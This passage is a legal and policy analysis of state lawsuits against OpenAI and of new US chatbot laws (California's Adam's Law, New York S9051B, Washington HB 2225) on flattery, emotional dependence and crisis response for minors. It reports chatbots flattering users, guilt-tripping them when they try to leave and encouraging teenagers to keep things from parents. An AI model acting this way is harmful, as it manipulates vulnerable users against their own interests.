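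Florida argues that breaking the federal act is an unfair practice under Florida law, rather than suing under the act itself. This keeps the claim in a state court and under state penalties. The difficult part is proving what OpenAI knew. Florida infers knowledge from widespread reporting that children use ChatGPT, but OpenAI can answer that knowing some users are under 13 is different from knowing that a particular user is. OpenAI's internal estimates of users' ages would be better evidence.

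*'OpenAI is hurting kids'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Arkansas and Montana also accuse OpenAI of unlawfully collecting young people's data. Arizona alleges that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information with it and sometimes discourages them from telling their parents the same things. If Arizona can prove this, the privacy claim also bears on users' wellbeing, because it is harder for other people to help a teenager who confides only in a chatbot.

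### What the states want and how OpenAI has answered

The eight states want courts to order changes to ChatGPT, impose civil penalties and award damages. They also want OpenAI to delete data, and they want limits on its development of models that can improve themselves. Arkansas is seeking $10,000 per violation and a pause on testing advanced models, according to *Arkansas sues OpenAI, alleging it misled users about ChatGPT safety* (Stan, 2026).

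The size of a penalty depends heavily on how a court counts violations. Florida's maximum is also $10,000, for violations that the company knew or should have known were unfair or deceptive. If a court counted 30 misleading advertisements, the most it could impose would be $300,000. If it counted each of 20,000 children whose data OpenAI had collected unlawfully, the maximum would be $200 million. (Both counts are invented.)

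OpenAI says it has built protections for children into ChatGPT, that many other AI products lack them, and that no system is perfect. The last point is a reasonable answer to a negligence claim, but it helps less against a deception claim, where the issue is whether the company told parents about the imperfections.

The company's better argument may be that the states' allegations are out of date. Fortune notes that they may all predate August 2026, when OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT for teenagers. Later improvements don't excuse earlier false claims, but they could persuade a judge that an order changing the product is less necessary. The states reply that the new version may be no less dangerous.

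### Florida and the later suits

Florida's complaint has ten counts, and only four are under the state's consumer protection statute. The others include negligence, strict product liability and public nuisance (a claim that OpenAI has endangered the health and safety of the community). The statute doesn't apply to claims for personal injury or death, which helps to explain the additional counts. But Florida has to prove causation to win on negligence, a problem that a deception claim avoids.

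In September, Florida asked for a temporary injunction that would restrict OpenAI before trial, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Florida Attorney General lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive officer*.

Texas has also sued OpenAI and Altman. Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims* describes allegations that ChatGPT often gives harmful advice and is addictive to children. Oregon sued OpenAI over child safety in November (Campbell, 2026, *Oregon is the latest state to sue OpenAI over child safety*). California sued the same month, alleging that OpenAI made deceptive safety claims and that its models could endanger the public (Scripps News, 2026, *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*), so its suit has less to do with users' wellbeing.

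In January 2026, Kentucky became the first state to sue a companion chatbot company, Character.AI. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* predicted that other states would adapt Kentucky's arguments to their own laws.

In December 2025 a bipartisan group of attorneys general wrote to OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and others to demand stronger safeguards, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Continues Fight to Protect Children* (2025). In the letter, which the Iowa Attorney General also published, they raised concerns about sycophantic outputs and listed the makers of Replika, Character.AI and Chai among the recipients. Recipients will find it harder to say later that they couldn't have known about the problem.

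### The federal inquiry and Italy's action against Replika

In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, to explain how they measure and limit their chatbots' effects on children and how they make money from engagement. The Commission used its power to study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law, so the orders didn't require any company to change its chatbot. It can use what it learns in later enforcement cases. A similar study of social media and video companies took nearly four years, from the orders in December 2020 to the staff report in September 2024.

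Italy's data protection authority acted much faster against Replika. In February 2023 it ordered Luka, the app's developer, to stop processing Italian users' data. The authority was worried about children and emotionally fragile people, and found that the app had no real age check. In 2025 it fined Luka €5 million for processing personal data without a valid legal basis, giving users inadequate privacy information and failing to check ages.

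European law requires a company to have a legal basis for every use of personal data, and a companion chatbot can hardly work without using personal data. The authority could therefore halt much of the service without proving that Replika had misled or injured any user. But a company can comply with these rules by improving its privacy notice, legal basis and age checks, while its chatbot continues to flatter lonely adults.

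### An operator that promises nothing

The operator of a companion app might never call it safe, and might state on the sign-up page that the chatbot is for entertainment, will usually take the user's side, and may make some people feel worse. An attorney general would then have no false promise to challenge in court.

A company's silence about a danger can be deceptive if the rest of its marketing gives a false impression, for example by showing a smiling therapist. Otherwise, the case probably has to rest on unfairness. In *International Harvester* (1984), the Federal Trade Commission held that a manufacturer had acted unfairly, but not deceptively, by failing to adequately warn farmers that hot fuel could erupt from its tractors.

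The imaginary operator would have a good defence to an unfairness claim by adults. They read a blunt warning and could have avoided the injury by not signing up, and some of them get real comfort from the app. The Commission's 1980 policy statement on unfairness also says that emotional harm will not ordinarily be enough. The same statement allows a small harm to a very large number of people to count as substantial, but an attorney general who argued this would need evidence that the app causes harm across its users. The case would be hard to win because the month-long trials found small effects or none.

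The claim is stronger if the operator lets children use the chatbot, since they are less able to judge the warning, or if the chatbot makes users feel guilty when they try to leave. Someone who earlier accepted a flattering companion didn't necessarily agree to being made to feel guilty. The state would still have to show that the resulting injury was substantial, and extra time spent in the app may not qualify.

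Companies that talk about safety therefore face the most risk under deception law. This could discourage them from publishing information such as OpenAI's estimates of how many users are in crisis. Competition limits this effect, since a company that wants parents' trust has to tell them something about safety, but the maker of a companion app for adults may have little to lose by staying quiet.

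Deceptive-claims cases also can do little for parents like Adam Raine's. Civil penalties normally go to the state, and a subscription refund is trivial compared with a death. An order to stop making false claims may leave the chatbot unchanged.

### Making rules by lawsuit

Critics object that suits like these let attorneys general and judges make policy that belongs to legislatures. A dozen courts may reach inconsistent conclusions about the same chatbot. A company may also settle because it can't risk the penalties, and the terms can then become an industry standard that no legislature voted for. Meta urged its competitors to adopt the safety measures in its settlement. The request to restrict self-improving models makes the objection more serious, because local judges would be limiting AI research under consumer fraud statutes.

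The attorneys general reply that legislatures already made the rule when they banned deception in general terms, because nobody could list every future way to mislead a customer. EPIC, a privacy group that supports this approach, writes in *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* that "No law has an AI exemption." Kansas's attorney general, Kris Kobach, adds that waiting for Congress would be foolish. He says in Opsahl (2026), *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT*, that members have introduced more than 150 bills and that most haven't had even a committee vote. Nebraska's attorney general, Mike Hilgers, wants parents from his state on the jury that decides what happened to its children.

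This reply works well for false advertising. OpenAI doesn't need a new statute to know that it shouldn't make false claims to parents, and twelve courts can enforce that rule without requiring twelve different chatbot designs. The reply works less well when a state asks a judge to decide how warm a chatbot should be or how long it should remember a conversation. Those decisions involve trade-offs between users who benefit and users who don't, and a ban on deception gives a judge little guidance on those trade-offs.

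## Duties of care written into statute

A legislature can settle in advance the trade-offs that a ban on deception leaves to judges. It can also decide whether a chatbot company owes its users a duty, so that families don't have to argue the point from old cases about therapists and church counsellors. Campaigners and politicians call many such laws "duties of care", but the laws impose at least four different obligations.

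### Four kinds of duty

An open duty requires a company to keep risk to a reasonable level and lets it decide how. California nearly adopted one in August 2026. A draft of SB 1119, the bill that became Adam's Law, would have required operators to ensure that their chatbots posed no "unreasonable risk" of certain harms to minors (CalMatters, 2026). This duty resembles ordinary negligence, except that a prosecutor could have enforced it before anyone was hurt.

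A duty to assess and mitigate is more limited. The legislature lists the relevant harms, and the company must investigate them, record its findings and take reasonable steps to reduce the risks. The enacted version of Adam's Law imposes this kind of duty, along with a set of specific rules.

A duty to run safe systems concerns a company's procedures more than individual results. Under the UK's Online Safety Act 2023, the regulator looks at whether a service has proportionate systems for keeping harmful material away from children, so one harmful message reaching a child doesn't prove a breach.

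A duty of loyalty forbids a company from putting its own interests ahead of the user's. North Carolina's 2025 bill SB 624 would impose one on chatbot platforms. This differs from a duty of care, because a company can take every precaution against injury and still pester its users just to sell more advertising.

Suppose a companion app starts phoning a fifteen-year-old whenever she hasn't chatted for a day, and sounds disappointed if she says she is busy.

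| Duty | Example | How it would apply to the phone calls |
|---|---|---|
| Open duty | SB 1119, August 2026 draft | Unlawful if they pose an unreasonable risk of harm, even if no legislator had thought of them |
| Assess and mitigate | Adam's Law as enacted | The operator must assess the feature if it materially changes the chatbot, then reduce any risk it identifies |
| Safe systems | UK Online Safety Act | The operator needs systems to keep harmful content from her, but the calls alone may not count as harmful content |
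| Loyalty | North Carolina SB 624 | Unlawful if they seriously conflict with her interests, even if they do her no lasting injury |

Adam's Law might also cover the calls under a specific rule that requires operators to take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from suggesting that a child needs to return frequently. But its rule on push notifications probably wouldn't apply to a phone call.

### AB 1064 and the ballot measure

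California's legislature first tried something stricter. *AB 1064* (California Legislature, 2025), which it passed in September 2025, would have barred operators from offering children a companion chatbot that was "foreseeably capable" of behaviour such as encouraging self-harm or violence, or having sexually explicit conversations. The state Senate had already narrowed the bill to the worst kinds of behaviour.

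A language model can produce almost any sentence if someone tries hard enough to make it. Suppose an operator's safeguards reduce the rate at which its chatbot encourages self-harm from one in 1,000 conversations about suicide to one in a million. The chatbot is now far safer, but the operator can still foresee that it will sometimes fail. On a literal reading of AB 1064, children still couldn't use it. Under an open duty, the operator would get credit for the improvement, because the test is whether the remaining risk is reasonable.

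Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed AB 1064 in October 2025, warning that it might "unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors' use of these products. Its supporters could reply that a court would probably have read "foreseeably" more sensibly, and that a company unable to control such behaviour shouldn't offer its chatbot to children. New York's legislature has passed a bill that builds on AB 1064's wording, according to an analysis for the California Assembly's privacy committee.

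In early 2026 Common Sense Media, the children's advocacy group that had sponsored AB 1064, joined OpenAI in proposing a ballot measure that would have put a chatbot law to California's voters. The measure covered age checks, risk assessments, content restrictions, privacy, audits and enforcement. In an open letter in March, a coalition of child safety and technology policy groups objected to OpenAI writing its own regulations. Children Now, another advocacy group, complained that the measure had "numerous loopholes" and serious limits on enforcement.

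The sponsors halted the campaign. By July, according to the committee, both supporters and opponents preferred to settle the matter in the legislature. Two parallel bills, SB 1119 and AB 2023, built on the measure's framework. Only SB 1119 became law. CalMatters' *AB 2023* (2026) records that AB 2023 moved to the inactive file on 30 August at the request of Senator Steve Padilla, the author of SB 1119. A company defending lawsuits over teenagers' suicides had therefore helped design the law's starting point, although legislators rewrote it several times afterwards.

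### Eleven days with an open duty

A late version of SB 1119 included a general duty to avoid unreasonable risk, but California never enacted one. LegiScan's *CA SB1119* (2026) lists amendments on 17 and 28 August, and the order of the versions suggests that the Assembly added the duty in the first and deleted it in the second. The Assembly passed the bill on 31 August. Summaries written from the mid-August text still describe the duty.

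The same late amendments removed two other provisions that could have made violations more expensive for companies. One would have let children and parents claim punitive damages, which punish a defendant instead of compensating the victim. The other would have counted every prohibited reply as a separate violation.

OpenAI may argue in the negligence cases that the deletion shows legislators considered a general duty of care and rejected it. That argument works for the statute itself but is much weaker for negligence, because Adam's Law leaves companies' obligations under other law in place. The deletion also does not show why legislators changed their minds. They may have disliked the idea, or thought that the courts would recognise such a duty anyway.

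### Covered harm

Adam's Law defines covered harm as any of four things that a child's use of a companion chatbot causes:

- reasonably foreseeable physical or financial harm
- "severe and reasonably foreseeable psychological or emotional harm to a reasonable child"
- a highly offensive intrusion on privacy rights that state or federal law protects
- discrimination that breaks state or federal law

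The California Chamber of Commerce and its allies accepted that three of these categories follow familiar legal standards. But they told the privacy committee that the psychological category was nearly impossible to apply because children differ so much in maturity and resilience. A company has to predict how a reasonable child would react to its chatbot, whether that child is six or seventeen. According to a Senate analysis reproduced by CalMatters, the Children's Advocacy Institute argued that the wording of this category was too narrow because California should not limit itself to protecting children from severe harm.

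Both objections have some force. Suicide and self-harm count as physical harm, so the "reasonable child" test doesn't apply to the deaths that prompted the law. It does apply to delusions and severe depression, where it could exclude the children most likely to suffer them. A company could argue that a thirteen-year-old who has had a psychotic episode isn't the reasonable child the legislature had in mind. Milder effects fall outside the definition. If a sycophantic chatbot made teenagers slightly less satisfied with their friends, as Ibrahim and colleagues found with adults, the harm wouldn't count as severe. A Virginia bill, SB 796, addresses emotional dependence directly, whereas in California dependence is covered only if it is serious enough to meet the general definition of harm.

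### The risk assessment

An operator that lets children use its chatbots must assess each new or substantially modified one before releasing it. In the assessment, the operator must summarise the results of any evaluation of each covered harm and describe the methods, including the public benchmarks and research it consulted. If it used only public benchmarks, it must justify running no tests of its own. It must also describe any child safety experts who helped with new methods. The operator can use one assessment for a set of comparable chatbots, or reuse one it carried out under a similar law.

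A modification is substantial if it materially changes what the chatbot does or how well it performs. OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o would probably have qualified. A formal assessment might not have stopped the release, but OpenAI would have had to include its expert testers' misgivings with its other evidence, or explain later why it hadn't.

After the assessment, the operator must take and document reasonable steps to reduce any risk to children "identified in the risk assessment". That wording makes the duty considerably narrower than in the version before the Assembly committee in July, which required operators to mitigate any reasonably foreseeable risk of covered harm to a child, whether or not they had identified it.

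An operator might test its chatbot on 5,000 single messages from a public benchmark and find nothing wrong, even though the chatbot's safeguards weaken after a hundred messages, a problem OpenAI has acknowledged in its own models. The operator must explain why it ran no other tests, but the law sets no standard for a good explanation. Because the operator never identified the risk, this provision doesn't require it to reduce that risk. Under an open duty, a prosecutor could argue that a reasonable company would have tested long conversations.

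Two other changes weakened the assessment. The July version required operators to consider data from actual use and differences between age groups, and the enacted law requires neither. The August draft would have made operators assess every existing chatbot by July 2027, but under the enacted law a chatbot already on the market needs an assessment only when its operator substantially modifies it. That will happen quickly at the large companies, which replace their models every few months, but a small companion app could go unchanged for years.

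The weaknesses would matter more if the law relied on assessment alone. The enacted text, which CalMatters publishes, also requires operators that admit children to follow detailed rules on crisis response, default settings and fourteen kinds of chatbot behaviour, whatever their assessments find.

### Starting dates

Adam's Law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the risk assessment and most of the other duties begin on 1 July, as Eichen and Leong explain. By the start of 2028, operators must have tested their safety controls on representative groups of children and parents, and the attorney general must have opened a channel for public complaints.

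The timetable appears to leave a gap in protections for minors. Since January 2026, SB 243 has required operators to remind users they know to be minors every three hours to take a break, and to take reasonable measures against sexually explicit material. Adam's Law repeals those rules, apparently from 1 January 2027, but its replacements don't start until six months later. SB 243's suicide protocol, which protects users of all ages, stays in force throughout.

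### Penalties and private suits

The attorney general, district attorneys and some city and county lawyers can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation, and up to $15,000 for each intentional one. They don't have to show that any child suffered a covered harm. Only the attorney general can ask for an injunction.

If an operator with 20,000 child users in California carelessly left push notifications on by default, a court could impose at most $100 million (20,000 × $5,000). If the operator also left persistent memory on, and the court treated that as a separate violation, the maximum would be $200 million. If it did both deliberately, the maximum would be $600 million.

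The August draft could have led to far larger penalties. If each of those children had received 30 excessively flattering replies, and each reply counted as a separate negligent violation, the maximum would have been 20,000 × 30 × $5,000, or $3 billion. The enacted law doesn't define what counts as a single violation, so a prosecutor could still try to count replies, but the deletion makes that argument harder. These figures are maximums, and a judge could impose much less.

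Private suits are more restricted. A child who suffers actual harm, or a parent on the child's behalf, can sue only over breaches of the rules on crisis protocols, safeguards for child users, default settings, notices that the chatbot is an AI, and the chatbot's behaviour. They cannot sue under Adam's Law over a skipped risk assessment or the sale of a child's data. Financial harm must exceed $1,000, and emotional harm must involve serious emotional distress. A successful claimant can recover actual damages and legal fees, and can ask for an injunction.

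By comparison, SB 243 gives any injured person at least $1,000 per violation. TechNet, an industry group, complained to the Assembly committee that one conversation could lead to a prosecution and two lawsuits, one under SB 243 and one under the new law. Legislators partly addressed this complaint by limiting private claims under the new law.

Adam's Law may do less for bereaved parents than its origins suggest. It lets a parent act on behalf of an injured child but doesn't mention the parent's own loss. In a case like *Raine*, the parents would still rely mainly on claims for negligence, product liability and wrongful death. They might use a breach of the statute to show a lack of care, as negligence per se, but not if the death happened before the law's duties took effect.

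Adam's Law gives adults like Zane Shamblin and Allan Brooks almost no protection unless an operator chooses to apply the children's protections to everyone instead of checking ages. Oakland Privacy, a civil liberties group, urged legislators to protect all users, but they limited the law to children.

### The British and Australian approaches

The British government also proposed a general statutory duty of care for online services, in 2019. The Online Safety Act, which Parliament passed in 2023, divided that proposed duty into many narrower ones. Services that children are likely to use must assess the risks to children and operate proportionate systems designed to prevent them from encountering the most harmful material, such as content that promotes suicide.

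Ofcom, the regulator, publishes codes of practice, and a company that follows the recommended measures is treated as having complied with the corresponding duties. This gives companies some of the certainty of a list of specific requirements, while letting Ofcom revise the details without a new Act. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Injured users can't sue under these duties, so they have to rely on Ofcom or on ordinary negligence law.

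The UK's Online Safety Act fits chatbots badly because Parliament wrote it mainly for social networks and search engines. Ofcom explained in November 2024 that the Act covers a chatbot service if users can share their own characters or the chatbot's output with one another, or if the chatbot searches several websites. On that basis, it covers services like Character.AI. But a companion chatbot that talks to one person in private and doesn't search the web can fall outside the main duties, even though this kind may be the most likely to foster dependence.

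In February 2026, the British government promised to bring all chatbot providers under the Online Safety Act's duties on illegal content. Encouraging suicide is a crime in Britain, so the change would address some of the worst replies alleged in American lawsuits. The duties wouldn't cover flattering a lonely user, which is legal.

In November 2024, Australia's government committed to a digital duty of care that is closer to the original British idea. Platforms would have to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm, supported by risk assessments. The proposal would shift the focus from removing individual posts to designing safer services. Its effect on chatbot users will depend on whether the legislation covers private conversations with an AI. Since March 2026, more specific industry codes, enforceable by Australia's online safety regulator, have required companion chatbots to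 protect children from sexual conversations and material that encourages self-harm.

### Bills in Congress

No US federal law specifically requires chatbot companies to test for harm to children or guard against it, as Americans for Responsible Innovation pointed out on 30 November 2026. Several bills would change this. The Kids Online Safety Act, which the Senate passed 91 to 3 in 2024 before it stalled in the House, would have required platforms to take reasonable care in designing their features to prevent listed harms, including eating disorders and compulsive use. Its sponsors reintroduced it in 2025, but they designed it for social media and games, so it would probably not cover one-to-one chatbots.

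The GUARD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025, would ban AI companions for minors rather than impose an open duty to make chatbots safe for them. The AI LEAD Act would instead extend product liability to AI systems.

Americans for Responsible Innovation wants a federal duty of care, along with safety tests and published results. As evidence, it cites Common Sense Media's October 2026 review of ChatGPT for Teens, which found that the product did not reliably direct teenagers in crisis to a hotline or a professional. It argues that a duty and a mandatory assessment could probably have caught the problem before release. That is plausible but hard to know, since a test finds only the kinds of failure it was designed to detect. The case for publishing results is stronger, because outsiders could then see what a company hadn't tested.

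### Loyalty to the user

The duty of loyalty comes from professions such as law and medicine. A client can't easily check a lawyer's work and has to reveal private matters to get help, so the law forbids the lawyer to exploit that trust. In *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016), the legal scholar Jack Balkin argued that some online companies are in a similar position because they know so much about their users. The comparison is more persuasive for a chatbot that someone confides in every night than for the search engines and social networks of 2016.

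North Carolina's SB 624, which has apparently not passed, would forbid platforms from designing chatbots or using people's data in ways that significantly conflict with the interests of the people who trust them. It would also require platforms to put users' psychological wellbeing ahead of engagement. Unlike Adam's Law, the bill would protect adults, and it would address conduct that is objectionable but seldom causes severe harm. One example is the guilt-inducing goodbyes that De Freitas and colleagues documented, which delay the user's exit for the company's benefit.

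Lina Khan and David Pozen made the best-known objection in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019). Directors already owe loyalty to the company and its shareholders, who profit when users stay longer, so requiring the company to be loyal to users as well may create conflicting duties. Supporters can answer that every company has to pursue profit within the law, and that a statute can specify which duty prevails.

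The duty of loyalty is harder to apply to sycophancy. Most participants in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment chose the flattering chatbot when they could compare it with others, so a court would have to decide whether loyalty means giving adults what they choose or what is good for them. Lawyers and doctors have professional standards to guide that decision, but companion apps don't. The duty is therefore easiest to apply when the company's interest plainly conflicts with the user's choice, such as when someone is trying to leave.

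### An open duty or a list

The main argument for an open duty is that companies invent features faster than legislatures can ban them. California's list covers push notifications but may miss phone calls, and by the time legislators add those, operators may have moved on. Companies also know their products best, but a statute that contains only a list may not require an operator to act on a new danger it discovers.

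Defenders of lists reply that companies need to know what the law requires before they are punished for breaking it. An engineer can check whether notifications are off but has no comparable way to check whether a chatbot's warmth poses an unreasonable risk, especially when the month-long trials found small effects or none. A company facing large penalties under a standard this vague may protect itself by refusing to discuss feelings at all, which would deprive some lonely or suicidal users of help. It may also remove lawful speech that a hostile prosecutor could call harmful. Free speech groups raised this fear about the Kids Online Safety Act.

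Carmakers and hospitals have worked under a duty of reasonable care for generations, and courts have gradually made that standard more definite by deciding cases. Most of the chatbot cases that have ended so far were settled, without a judgment that could clarify what the standard requires of chatbot companies. For the first few years, companies under an open-ended duty would therefore have little guidance beyond the statute's wording.

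Detailed lists of duties can also make operators over-cautious. Under Adam's Law, an operator that keeps children out only has to check ages and publish how it does so, which is much cheaper than complying with everything else. Some operators will probably exclude teenagers for that reason. Character.AI announced a ban on under-18s after families sued it, when it faced open-ended liability and no detailed list. Whether such bans are over-cautious depends on how much the chatbots were helping teenagers, which the research on adults can't settle.

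The industry's arguments show that neither specific rules nor broad standards are always better. The Chamber of Commerce's coalition found an early ban on "excessively sycophantic" replies too subjective and asked the committee to list specific conduct instead. TechNet objected to fixed limits on session length because they "substitute for" each operator's own risk assessment, and gave the example of a seventeen-year-old using a general assistant for schoolwork. Both objections are reasonable. A ban on harmful sycophancy addresses the right problem but is hard to apply, while a time limit is easy to follow but will be wrong for some users.

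A legislature can combine specific rules with an open duty of care by matching the remedy to how clear the rule is. Large penalties per child make sense for leaving notifications on, because the operator knew what the law required. For an unforeseen danger, the attorney general could first seek an order to fix the product, with penalties only if the company ignores it. California's August draft attached the same penalties to both, so an operator could have owed $5,000 for every affected child because a court later disagreed with it about what was reasonable. That may have made the open duty harder to pass.

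## Rules on flattery, emotional dependence and crisis response

Most early chatbot laws required companies to disclose information. Some newer ones regulate how the chatbot behaves in conversation, such as whether it may praise a child lavishly or say that it missed her. Zweifel-Keegan writes that in many ways these bills "seek to regulate loneliness". One reason to go beyond disclosure is that labelling a reply as AI made no detectable difference in Cheng and colleagues' experiments.

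New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed S9051B on 28 October 2026. The bill, *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (New York State Senate, 2026), lists twelve "unsafe" features that operators may not provide to under-18s. Adam's Law lists fourteen kinds of behaviour towards children. *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (Washington State Legislature, 2026) lists eight "manipulative engagement techniques". The New York and Washington laws take effect on 1 January 2027, six months before California's behaviour rules take effect.

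New York's wording could still change. The governor can agree with legislators on changes, called chapter amendments, around the time she signs a bill, according to MultiState's *New York Passes Sweeping AI Legislation Targeting Chatbots and Pricing* (2026). The comparisons here use the text the legislature passed in June.

### What the three states forbid

| Behaviour towards a minor | California | New York | Washington |
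|---|---|---|---|
| Claiming to be human or to feel | Claiming to be human, sentient, conscious or capable of emotion | Suggesting it is human, alive or has human emotions, even as a fictional character | Claiming to be human; simulating distress or guilt when the user wants to leave |
| Romance | Expressing or simulating romantic interest | Implying any personal relationship | Mimicking a romantic partnership |
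| Praise | Excessive praise that is disproportionate to the context | Flattery or sycophancy | Excessive praise designed to foster attachment or prolong use |
| Emotional reliance | Encouraging reliance on the chatbot for emotional support | Unprompted questions about feelings that go beyond a direct response | Prompting the user to return for emotional support; promoting exclusive reliance |
| Breaks | Discouraging breaks or suggesting the child needs to return often | Not listed | Much the same as California |
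| Outside help | Discouraging the child from raising health or safety concerns with a suitable adult | Encouraging secrecy about the chats, isolation or avoidance of help | Encouraging isolation or withholding information from trusted adults |

The rule against claiming to be human is the easiest to justify, because the claim is false and a child might believe it. But many chatbots play characters. Phillips, in *The Ticker Tape*, quotes a Character.AI version of Oscar Wilde that, when asked whether he is human, answers "I am quite human, I assure you". Few adults would believe this. New York's rule expressly covers fictional characters, so a chatbot that lets a sixteen-year-old interview Wilde for a school project could break it. California bans "claiming" to be human, and a court might decide that a line in obvious role-play isn't a claim. Washington's rule against such claims also covers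 adult users.

New York's ban on implying a personal relationship covers romance, friendship, professional relationships and the role of an authority figure, so the law doesn't mention romance by name. A homework chatbot that introduces itself to a fourteen-year-old in New York as "your maths tutor" may therefore be unlawful. Oregon's new law is much narrower and deals with simulated romance and emotional dependence, according to MultiState's *Pacific Northwest States Pass Companion Chatbot Legislation*.

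The states' rules differ most on praise. California's rule depends on whether the praise was disproportionate, so someone has to judge the work or conduct that the chatbot praised. Washington's depends on what the praise was designed to do. An operator whose model flatters users as an accidental result of training could argue that nobody designed the praise to foster attachment, and Yang and colleagues' finding that sycophancy appears before preference training would support that argument. New York's rule has neither qualification and doesn't define "flattery" or "sycophancy".

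Washington's rule on simulated distress almost exactly fits the guilt-inducing goodbyes that De Freitas and colleagues documented. California can treat many of them as attempts to discourage breaks. New York has no rule about breaks, so it would have to treat them as "emotional appeals", which it also bans, although its attorney general can use regulations to add other features that simulate companionship.

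California and Washington also prohibit chatbots from asking for gifts or purchases as though the relationship depended on them, which is probably the least controversial rule on either state's list.

### Reasonable measures or a flat ban

Operators in California and Washington must take "reasonable measures" to prevent the listed behaviour. If an operator tests its chatbot properly, trains it not to flatter children and fixes the problems it finds, a few flattering replies don't put it in breach. New York instead makes it unlawful to provide an unsafe feature. The law firm Fox Rothschild describes this as an outright prohibition, and the bill's text supports that reading.

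Suppose an operator sends 50 million replies a month to minors in New York and, despite its safeguards, one in 10,000 is forbidden, for a total of 5,000. New York's maximum penalty is $25,000 per violation, so if a court treated each forbidden reply as a violation, the operator could owe up to $125 million for a month in which 99.99% of its replies complied. In California, the operator could argue that its measures were reasonable because the rate was so low.

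New York's ban is stricter than California's on almost every behaviour it lists, at least until a court or the attorney general reads it more narrowly. It bans "design features", defined to cover those that generate a forbidden output "at any point" in an interaction, and the text makes no exception for careful operators. This wording weakens the argument that one stray reply from a model trained not to flatter isn't a design feature. Accepting that argument would bring the law closer to California's.

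New York's law also covers more products. It applies to any generative AI system that gives ongoing, adaptive responses in natural language, whether or not it can sustain a relationship. The Business Council of New York State's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* objected that an earlier draft would catch homework tools, language-learning apps and coding assistants. The later text exempts customer service, research and technical assistance tools only if they can't respond on other topics, so a general assistant like ChatGPT isn't exempt.

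California is tougher in other ways. Injured children can sue under Adam's Law, while S9051B leaves enforcement to the attorney general. Washington treats a violation as a breach of its consumer protection act, under which individuals can also sue.

### Five replies to a teenager

The differences in wording matter most for ordinary replies that a kind adult might give. All five examples are invented, and in each the operator knows the user is under 18.

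A fourteen-year-old pastes in a weak essay and asks whether it is ready to hand in. The chatbot replies, "Great start! Your opening really grabs the reader. The second paragraph needs some evidence." The opening is ordinary. A teacher might say the same to keep a discouraged pupil writing, and would call the praise proportionate. Another reader would object that the pupil asked for a judgement and got a false one. In Washington, the operator has a good defence, because the praise leads into a correction and doesn't seem designed to create attachment. In New York, the dispute is only about whether the word "flattery" includes routine encouragement.

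A fifteen-year-old writes that her grandmother has died. The chatbot says, "I'm so sorry. She clearly meant a lot to you. Would you like to tell me about her?" California would probably allow this reply, since "I'm so sorry" is a convention and hardly a claim to feel grief. New York bans outputs that suggest the chatbot experiences human emotions, as well as unsolicited emotional questions that go beyond a direct response. The question about the grandmother could be read as a direct response to news of her death, or as an invitation to confide when the girl had only reported a fact. Asking the next day how the funeral went would more clearly break New York's rules, because they forbid the chatbot to use personal information from an earlier session.

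California's rule concerns suggestions that a child needs to return *frequently*. Suppose a chatbot tells a sixteen-year-old the night before an exam, "Good luck! Come back tomorrow and tell me how it went." One such invitation doesn't obviously suggest a need to return frequently, but the same line every night would. An operator therefore can't apply this rule by checking replies one at a time.

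A chatbot might tell a gay sixteen-year-old who is afraid of his father, "You don't have to tell your parents until you feel safe." Read literally, Washington's law counts this as encouraging a minor to withhold information from his parents. The better reading is that the law forbids such encouragement only as a technique for starting or prolonging an emotional relationship with the chatbot, because it defines all the techniques it lists that way. California's rule is safer for this boy because it covers only discouragement from sharing health or safety concerns, and a separate clause lets the chatbot give children information about abuse and other unsafe circumstances. But a cautious company might have its chatbot avoid the subject in every state.

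Finally, a seventeen-year-old writes, "I can't do this any more," and the chatbot asks, "Are you thinking about killing yourself?" Crisis counsellors often ask this directly, and the answer matters because the message might only be about homework. But it is also an unsolicited question about the user's state of mind. A court would probably allow it as a direct response to the message, though an engineer who has to comply by January may be less sure of that.

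In *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026), Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a policy group, asked "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". The Reason Foundation made a similar complaint about Washington's bill in *Washington’s companion chatbot bill leaves important details open-ended* (2026) and asked for objective requirements that a company can test. The examples largely support these critics, but mainly on praise and sympathy. It is clear without a finer definition that a chatbot shouldn't tell a child to keep self-harm secret or say that it will be heartbroken if she logs off.

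### Steps in a crisis response protocol

An operator's crisis response protocol for users at risk of suicide or self-harm normally starts with detecting that risk. Washington requires operators to use "reasonable methods" to identify suicidal thoughts and self-harm, including eating disorders. Adam's Law relies on the operator being able to tell when a threat is credible and imminent, but doesn't specify a method or an acceptable error rate.

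An operator can use different detection thresholds for different responses. Suppose 100,000 teenagers use a chatbot in a month and 100 of them are in real danger. A sensitive detector catches 95 of those 100 but flags 2,000 others, while a stricter one catches 60 and flags 40 others.

| Detector | Teenagers in danger it catches | False alarms | Share of alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 95 of 100 | 2,000 | 95% |
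| Strict | 60 of 100 | 40 | 40% |

The sensitive detector is suitable for showing a helpline number, because an unnecessary number does little harm. If the operator used it to alert parents, it would frighten 2,000 families for no reason. But the strict detector misses 40 teenagers in danger, so an operator might have trained staff review the cases that only the sensitive one flags. (These figures are invented too.)

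The second step is referral. Adam's Law requires timely support within the service and a clear referral to an appropriate crisis service, such as a hotline or text line. By OpenAI's own account, Adam Raine received many referrals, which suggests that referral alone may not achieve much. The chatbot's other replies may matter more, and California's protocol must also reduce the risk that the chatbot promotes suicide or self-harm.

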